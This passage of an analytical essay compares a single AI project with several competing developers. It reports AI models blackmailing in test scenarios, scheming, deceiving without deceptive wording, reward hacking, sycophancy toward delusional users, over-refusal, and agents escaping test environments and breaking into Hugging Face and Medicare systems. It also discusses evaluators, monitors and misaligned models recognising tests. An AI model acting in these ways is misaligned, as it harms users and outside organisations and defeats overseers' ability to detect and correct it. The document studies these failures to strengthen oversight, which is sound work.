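This range matters most in the best-shot case, where catastrophe requires every developer to fail. If a lone developer's risk is p₁ and competition multiplies each developer's risk by r, the chance that all five fail is roughly β × r × p₁. Five developers are therefore safer than one when r is below about 1/β. With p₁ at 10% and β at 0.2, competition could quadruple each developer's risk and five would still be safer than one. With β at 0.8, a 25% increase in each developer's risk would cancel the advantage of having five.

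## How a single project finds its own mistakes

A lone developer's systems will almost certainly share flaws unless it deliberately builds them in different ways. Several developers' systems may share flaws too, but a lone developer has no competitor that has tried something else, so it has to notice for itself if its approach to alignment is wrong. It risks epistemic monoculture, in which everyone who studies a question relies on the same methods and assumptions, so nobody is well placed to find mistakes in them.

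### How a wrong idea could last

Suppose a single project aligns its models by rewarding good behavior in simulated emergencies. The team behind this method gets most of the staff and computing power, so it produces most of the results. A small team studying the models' internal workings produces few results, which looks like a reason to give it even fewer resources. After a few years, nobody knows whether the neglected method would have worked.

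The project's tests may also rest on the same assumption as its training, that a model's behavior in a simulation reveals its goals. Suppose the staff think a new model is 50% likely to be aligned. They believe that an aligned model always passes a certain test and that a misaligned one fails it 90% of the time. Two passes then raise their confidence to 99%. But if a misaligned model can recognize the test, it will pass every time, so the staff should stay at 50% however often they repeat the test, even though each pass makes them more confident.

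At a single project, a researcher who saw the problem would take a risk by arguing with their employer, because they might have nowhere else to work. One participant in the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note suggested that the lack of competing employers could also let a single project pay AI researchers less.

Unpopular teams would also have fewer outside successes to point to. In a comment on Heninger's *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025), one reader imagines Microsoft's AI team in 2021 competing with its quantum computing team for a shrinking budget. The AI team gets promotions if OpenAI then releases ChatGPT, but loses its jobs if a quantum company makes a breakthrough instead. So another company's success can lead managers to keep an idea they were about to drop. Universities could still publish results that contradicted a lone project, but probably only on weaker models, and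 the project could reply that its own models were different.

Another commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note pointed out that a project's progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as which research to fund and how to design tests. The commenter expected a single project to make worse decisions than the best of several competitors. Its leaders might not realize this, since they would have no competitor to compare it with.

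### Settling too early

Even people who reason well and share all their evidence can settle on the wrong method. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers who must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one, and only their work produces evidence about it.

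Suppose that the new treatment really is better, but that both trials of it go slightly badly. Each disappointing result had a 40% chance of happening if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. A researcher who sees one should therefore multiply the odds in favor of the new treatment by

0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

If all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic one's confidence in the new treatment drops from 66% to 46%. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, and nobody discovers the mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

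If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, and not a colleague's unlucky one, she would still have put the chance at about 56% and run at least one more trial of the better treatment. The next trial would have had a 60% chance of going well, and a good result would have brought her estimate back to 66%.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. Groups found the better option more often when each researcher saw only two neighbors' results than when everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. In groups of six, a disappointing round made about four times as many people switch when everyone saw all the results as in the most reliable arrangement.

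A single project with shared data and regular meetings resembles the group in which everyone sees everything. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sharing less helps only on hard problems. Zollman had given the two options success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the better one to 51%, the advantage of sharing less fell below two percentage points for a group of ten, and at 52.5% it disappeared. Large groups gained little from sharing less even at Zollman's original rates. With 100 researchers, the group that shared everything was right 99.1% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the group that shared only with neighbors was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

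Alignment could well be a hard problem in this sense, with few teams, little data on dangerous failures, and methods that look equally good on weak models. However, evidence in Zollman's model misleads people only by chance, so more evidence eventually corrects them. If misaligned models can recognize a test, more results from that test would not correct the project's mistake, however it shared them, and it would need a different kind of test.

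Rosenstock and colleagues also offer a better remedy than hiding data. Researchers who are stubborn or like to explore will keep working on an unpopular option even after seeing everyone's results. A single project could hire such people and protect their budgets. It should still make them share their data, because *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) found that groups with both extreme beliefs and limited information never agree. The project would probably have to fund this exploration deliberately. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) explains that individuals tend to explore too little because trying an unpromising option hurts the person who tries it but benefits the whole group.

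Meetings can cause a similar problem. In another of Zollman's examples, people try to guess whether a bag holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three and then announces a guess. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said red. You know that the first person drew at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, so you sensibly say red as well. So does everyone after you, and the group never learns what you saw. A project could avoid much of this by asking its safety staff to write down their estimates and reasons before they hear anyone else's.

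### Teams that think differently

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, offer a more general argument for variety. In their model, each problem solver starts from a proposed solution and improves it until they get stuck. Under certain conditions, a randomly chosen team does better than a team of the best individuals. If a project picks the best performers from a very large pool, it will tend to pick people who think alike and get stuck in the same places. By diversity, Hong and Page mean different ways of approaching a problem, not differences of race, gender or age (University of Michigan, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*).

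For example, suppose that an AI system has ten faults. The best reviewers each find the same seven, so a team of three finds seven. Three weaker reviewers find only five each, but one finds faults 1 to 5, another 4 to 8, and the third 6 to 10. Together they find all ten. If they had all found faults 1 to 5, their team would have found only five, fewer than the team of best reviewers.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed". She argues that their theorem has an error and that the corrected version is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that wherever one solver gets stuck, someone else in the population can make progress. A large enough random team will therefore include all the skills it needs, while the team of experts is in effect copies of one person who can't always solve the problem. The example above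 has the same weakness, because the three weaker reviewers were chosen to cover every fault.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, was less critical. It concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models do not reliably show whether or when it does. A project shouldn't replace its best alignment researchers with random ones because of this theorem. It should still check whether its reviewers all miss the same faults, which it could do by planting faults in a test system and comparing which ones each reviewer finds.

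### Did centralization hold back fusion?

The commenters who disagreed about the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion machine that confines hot gas with magnets, were partly arguing about timing. One critic of centralization argued that if poor technology had been the only obstacle, somebody should have tried each improvement as it arrived. For example, researchers could have put ceramic superconductors into tokamaks in the 1990s and would have learned something even if the machines had not produced power. Instead, many companies started at about the same time, with different ideas about which advances mattered. The critic conceded that a single new technology they all used would explain the timing, but doubted there was one.

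Heninger, who used to work in the fusion industry, describes a similar case. High-temperature superconductors had existed for decades, but mostly as brittle specks on a special base. In 2018, researchers at MIT made them into a strong metal-backed tape. The tape allowed magnetic fields twice as strong as those planned for ITER, the giant international tokamak, and the stronger fields cut the size and cost of a reactor by a factor of eight. According to Heninger, most companies that grew out of academic fusion research plan to use the tape. That supports the physics explanation, though some companies, such as Helion, follow quite different designs.

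The tokamak also deserved some of its popularity, because outsiders had checked the design before researchers concentrated on it. After getting surprisingly good results in Moscow, Soviet scientists invited a British team in 1969 to measure the temperature inside the machine.

Better magnets probably explain much of the recent progress with tokamaks. It is harder to know whether another design would have worked sooner, because so few people had the money to find out. The same problem arises in Zollman's medical example, where nobody learns more about a treatment once everyone has abandoned it.

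### Failure estimates at NASA

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA to estimate the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000.

The accident happened on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

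NASA had information about the danger before it launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, and a failed seal caused the accident. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA's managers challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

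This is evidence that a single organization can ignore people within it who clearly see a danger. But a rival space agency would probably not have seen the damaged seals, so competition might not have exposed the danger either. The objectors worked for a separate company, but that didn't help much because the company depended on NASA for business.

A project corrects a mistake only if someone notices it and someone with authority acts on it. If a testing team notices 80% of serious faults and leaders act on half its warnings, the project corrects 40%. A team that notices only 60% but can stop a launch without anyone's permission would correct more.

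### A second weapons laboratory

The United States had two competing laboratories within a single government program to develop nuclear weapons. In the early 1950s, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted a rival to Los Alamos, which had designed the first atomic bombs. Teller thought Los Alamos was not pursuing the hydrogen bomb hard enough. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the program, opened the second laboratory at Livermore in 1952.

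Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, produced much smaller explosions than its designers expected. It later designed the compact warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Livermore and Los Alamos have also reviewed each other's weapons, so each has had outside experts with the clearance and skill to question its work.

The example shows that a single owner can maintain real rivals for decades, but not that its leaders will want to. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed the new laboratory, as did the director of Los Alamos. Pressure from Congress and the Air Force, which considered setting up its own laboratory, helped overcome their resistance. The critics had a point, because Los Alamos was making progress. It tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb two months after Livermore opened.

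Livermore's founders also wanted more and better weapons, not a more cautious program. An AI project that judged its rival teams by how capable their models were could re-create the race that centralization was supposed to end. To get the teams to find mistakes, it would have to reward them for doing so.

### What a single project could do

A lone project can see all its own data, an advantage that rivals would find hard to match. Suppose a worrying behavior appears about once in 2,000 long tests, and researchers investigate only after seeing it twice. A project that runs 5,000 tests has about a 71% chance of seeing it at least twice. If five companies run 1,000 tests each and share nothing, each has about a 9% chance, and there is about a 38% chance that at least one of them investigates. This assumes that the behavior is equally common in every company's models. A project that pooled its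 data would be well placed to find rare faults that its tests can detect.

The project could also fund two or three alignment teams with different methods, and have a separate team try to make their models fail. These teams would be less independent than separate companies, since they would share leaders and probably some training data. They could still disagree usefully if the project let them choose their own tests and hire their own staff.

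The project's leaders probably wouldn't suppress pooled data, because they need it to build better models. But NASA's experience suggests that they could still dismiss what it shows. They could ignore written estimates from staff just as easily, but these take little effort to collect and would at least leave a record of who had warned whom.

Testers can be formally separate from a project and still depend on it. Before the Challenger accident, some of NASA's safety staff reported to the managers whose hardware they checked. After the accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters. When the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for funding, and they recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding. An AI project's testers would need the same independence, along with the power to block a training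 run and to report to someone outside the project.

A project short of money could easily cut rival teams, as it could extra model families, so rival teams seem likely to last only if someone other than the project's leaders funds them. Livermore had its own site, staff and supporters in Washington, which made it much harder to close than a team in the same building. An international project like MacAskill's might give its teams similar protection if different member countries funded different laboratories. A national project would need a legislature or another agency to control part of the budget and to keep funding a team that had found nothing wrong for years.

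## Rival developers testing each other's models

A lone developer has to pay for its own critics and protect them from its managers, while a developer with competitors already has outsiders who know how to build a frontier model and would like to find fault with its models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each tested the other's models for signs of misalignment, and they published their results on the same day in August.

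### The 2025 exchange

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the same six models. Each company relaxed some of the filters it normally applies to its models in public use, so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

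An auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 that would help with almost any request, did much of Anthropic's testing. Researchers gave it 250 short descriptions of situations to try. One told it to pose as a partner in a wealth management firm and create a file saying that the firm would push all its clients into riskier investments starting the next day. The agent played this role and invented the files that the tested model opened. GPT-4.1 readily cooperated, recommending cryptocurrency and funds that invest borrowed money for a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income.

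The agent held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns, 16 from each side, and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 scored them, usually without being told which model was being tested, and the researchers also reviewed conversations themselves.

Bowman and colleagues found that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, but all of them did something concerning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks, make drugs and write spyware, often after a simple direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same things but took more persuading, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious. Overall, o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, though it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate test, another Claude agent looked for weaknesses in each model 50 times without seed prompts, and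 o3 lost its advantage.

Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst conversations, a model first urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then encouraged the delusions a few messages later. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most. GPT-4.1 congratulated one simulated user who was coming off an antipsychotic drug and thought someone they knew could put out streetlights by walking under them.

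The agent found little sign of self-preservation, but this is weak evidence because its scenarios were so complicated that the agent and the scoring model often lost track of them. Bowman and colleagues therefore published no scores for self-preservation. They got clearer results from fictional scenarios that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand to give a model the chance to blackmail someone or cause other harm. GPT-4.1 misbehaved about as often as the Claude Sonnet models. In a modified version of the scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%.

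OpenAI used 13 simulated jobs it had designed with Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that the tool would help greatly. OpenAI ran each job 100 times and counted how often the model schemed. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, and the two companies' models showed almost no difference. In other tests, the Claude models kept to their operator's instructions slightly better than o3, but jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked on them more often than on o3 or o4-mini.

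One of OpenAI's smaller tests bears on whether different developers' models fail in the same ways. OpenAI told each model to act as a math tutor and never give away full solutions, then sent it messages meant to make it break that rule. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, but they gave in to different messages. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority or sympathy, such as an urgent exam, but tended to accept claims that the rules had changed, while o3 showed the opposite pattern. However, five of the six models were sycophantic, which suggests a common cause.

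### What the companies learned

OpenAI concluded that Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed its own results and research priorities, although some scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, went beyond its usual tests. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its models and found many ways to improve its tests. Neither company's published lessons include a serious fault that it had learned about only from its rival, though the companies might have chosen not to publicize one. The exercise seems to have given each company a useful second opinion rather than exposed serious faults that it had missed.

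Both companies warned readers not to make precise comparisons. Anthropic built its tools for Claude, which is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with them in about 6% of conversations. Using a Claude model as judge might also have favored Claude, since Goel and colleagues found that AI judges prefer models that make mistakes like their own, but any such bias was too small to stop o3 from doing well. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests against its own smaller models, so the tests may have missed faults specific to Claude.

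The testers also had limited access, and Anthropic could not use tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and noticed that Opus 4 often deceived without using any language of deception, whereas o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie. Such faults are hard to find from a model's answers alone.

More importantly, both companies tested only models that were already public. A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that time. A rival that tests the released version might find a fault that the next model would inherit, but the test would come too late to prevent an alignment failure during the developer's internal use.

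### Why rivals look, and why they see so little

Rivals have a commercial reason to find faults in each other's models, and they can test publicly available ones without a special agreement. Anthropic had already published results for OpenAI's models in its blackmail experiments, and Zhang and colleagues' study of models' values covered models from four companies.

The same rivalry gives a company good reasons to keep its unreleased models from competitors. The models could reveal its plans, and a competitor could use their private reasoning to train its own. Relations can also break down. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools the same month the two published their results, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms by using Claude in building new GPT models. Although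 the dispute was not about the safety tests, a company could also cut off the access its competitor needs for testing.

Two rivals that test each other may also go easy on each other, since each could expect the same treatment in return. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This is a sensible way to prevent errors, but it would also make it easy to soften criticism, although there is no evidence that either company used it for that.

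Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because the exercises take so much organizing. They thought publishing test materials for others to use would often be more practical.

Companies have shown neutral outsiders more than they showed each other in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, and each could approve which of its non-public evidence METR published.

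### Assessors inside the companies

Amodei's September plan for slowing AI development began with embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic wanted outsiders to understand its systems as well as it did.

METR's team at Anthropic has six members. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing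 what it hides.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for assessors, and METR is in the highest. Assessors in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in that tier, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that big banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, and argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic produces. Anthropic also chose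 METR itself, whereas a bank's examiners answer to a regulator.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. They will examine whether training rewarded such behavior, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards the model for success), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

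In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks a particular assessment needs, instead of general access like an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

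Much of this work covers unreleased models or training runs, which a rival can't see. Outsiders with good access do find problems. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

### Who controls what the public reads

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control. But in early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that the claim about control did not fit all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacted confidential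 information but was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. But Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture when there is a strong reason. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

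These precautions are understandable, but they can keep an assessor who finds a subtle fault at one company from looking for it at the next, even though that person would be ideal for the job. Stricter separation therefore reduces what the public gains from having one organization assess several developers.

Competition can keep important evidence out of a published assessment, as a separate METR investigation shows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave researchers internal data and interviews so they could judge how much AI was speeding up its work. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, and published its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material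 included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That defense is reasonable, but the need for such secrecy is a drawback of having several developers. A lone developer would have fewer competitors to hide its methods from, though it would still worry about foreign projects and newcomers.

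OpenAI's contract with Apollo has similar terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Evaluators may hold back even when a contract lets them speak. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, stood by their findings on OpenAI's July incident but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their choices in the write-up. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their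 findings and protection from retaliation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. The company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, including by passing some to an outside AI safety organization, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The reports did not identify the organization or the information, or link the firings to the investigation.

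The researchers gave a different account in an open letter and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job, without giving more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak also said he had repeatedly warned about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning, according to RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

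OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also agreed with the researchers that keeping frontier models open to monitoring would take a commitment from the whole industry.

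Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the breach was. Either way, the dismissals could make outside assessment harder. Assessors depend on employees to explain strange results and mention tests that nobody wrote up. Employees who are unsure what they may share, and have just seen three colleagues lose their jobs over it, will probably say less.

### What a rival adds

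Rivals' staff have trained frontier models and seen them go wrong, and they have written tests that the other company hasn't trained its models to pass. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can try every useful test. But an outside assessor can also hire people with that experience and supply different tests. It can see unreleased models as well, which matters more for preventing an alignment failure.

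The rival's motive is harder to replace. An assessor that reports a fault in a developer's model risks losing a contract, whereas a competitor that reports one in a public model does not. The assessor's position would be worse with a lone developer, because it would have no other frontier company to work for. It would also have less to compare its results with. When the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, for instance, they used two OpenAI models as reference points (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*).

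Competitors can also push each other to let assessors in. OpenAI's agreements followed a pledge to match Anthropic's, though they may not fully match, as Mowshowitz argues. A lone developer would have no competitor to embarrass it into giving access, so a government would probably have to require the access and pay the assessors. The assessors could then have more freedom than METR has now, because the developer would have fewer trade secrets to protect.

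Good assessors would weaken this part of the case for several developers. Suppose, as before, that each developer has a 10% chance of building a misaligned system that its own tests miss. If assessors catch half of these systems, the expected number that go uncaught is 0.05 with one developer and 0.1 with two. Rivals would then have to catch half of the systems the assessors missed just to make two developers as safe as one. Those systems would be the hardest to catch, and the 2025 exercise gives no reason to think that rivals would catch so many.

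The answer changes if the lone developer lets in only weak assessors. If those assessors catch 10% of its misaligned systems, its expected number of failures is 0.09. Two developers with better assessors would expect 0.08 failures between them if each also caught a fifth of the other's misaligned systems that the assessors missed.

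## Learning from other developers' failures

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, each found few serious faults that the other had missed. But a developer can also learn from a rival's accidents. In 2026, AI agents from four companies broke into other organizations' computers during testing or training, and these incidents give some evidence of how well developers learn from each other.

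### Four conditions

One developer's failure protects the others only if people survive it, someone notices it, someone tells the other developers, and its cause applies to them too. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%.

A high common-cause share makes a lesson more useful, because the other developers probably have the same flaw. But they may fail before the lesson reaches them. Suppose five developers share a flaw that will cause an accident at each of them at a random time in the next year. If the first to have an accident warns the others a month later, there is a 65% chance that none of the others has had an accident yet. If the warning takes three months, the chance is 24%.

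### The incidents of 2026

| Developer | Date of breach | How the developer found out | When it found out | When the public learned of its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July 11–13 | Investigated odd activity on its own systems | July 19–21 | July 21 |
| Anthropic | From April | Searched its records | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Meta | Not stated | A contractor told it | Late July | August 5 |
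| Google | May | A contractor told it | Late July | September 18 |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | June 18 | Searched its records | By August 12 | Late September |

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, about six days after the breach ended. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21.

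OpenAI could have noticed the problem much earlier. The behavior behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI promises tighter security for research systems, more monitoring of models' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents.

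Anthropic said it began searching its own records on July 23 in response to OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In these incidents, which began in April, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, promised closer monitoring of its tests and contractors, and urged other developers to search their records too.

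The tests came from Irregular, a cybersecurity company that also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about this until Anthropic's search. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told every affected developer by the end of the month, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

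On August 4, OpenAI disclosed a breach with the same cause, according to Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). Meta disclosed its own breach on August 5, after a news site had reported it earlier that day. Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts, CBS News reports in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.

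Google said nothing publicly until September 18, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Google had told the three companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. It did not think it needed to tell the public, because Gemini had stopped each time it identified the target as a real company. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* adds that Google did not consider the break-ins to be misalignment.

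OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had retrieved non-public data from Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. The agent was researching medical spending on June 18 when it got into a Medicare statistics website. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told the government on September 10 by emailing a public address for security tips. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days later.

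At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email. He apologized and said OpenAI would now notify victims before it had all the facts. It had recently notified the state of New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breach of Australian government websites.

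### Which lessons spread

OpenAI's first announcement clearly led Anthropic to search its records. It probably also exposed the breaches at Meta and Google, through Anthropic's search and Irregular's warnings. The warning reached the other developers about ten days after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast. But Anthropic's first breach happened in April and Google's in May. If Anthropic had noticed its first breach immediately and told Irregular, Irregular could have fixed the fault before Gemini broke into anything.

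Irregular, the developers' shared contractor, was therefore both a shared cause of failure and a good way to spread the lesson. Without it, Meta and Google would have had to recognize the problem from Anthropic's public account, and might have looked less carefully.

The rivals mostly reported searching old records and making tests more secure. There is less evidence that they changed how they train models, although training may have been the deeper problem at OpenAI. Bengio suspects that earlier training had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it. If so, any company that uses automated scoring could have the same fault, even with secure test environments.

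Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check explanations like this one. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days the three spent at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research. They found that the agents worked out a general way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, but Redwood's web version of the findings gives a start date of June 26. Neither period includes May, when the behavior emerged.

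METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. It wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Other developers need these investigations to find out whether their own models could fail for the same reasons.

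### Disclosures since October

In October, OpenAI added four incidents from June to its public list, bringing the total to 19. It learned of three of the four only in August or September, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic for misalignment.

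Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialized processors to review old data, and that it had notified more than 100 organizations of incidents.

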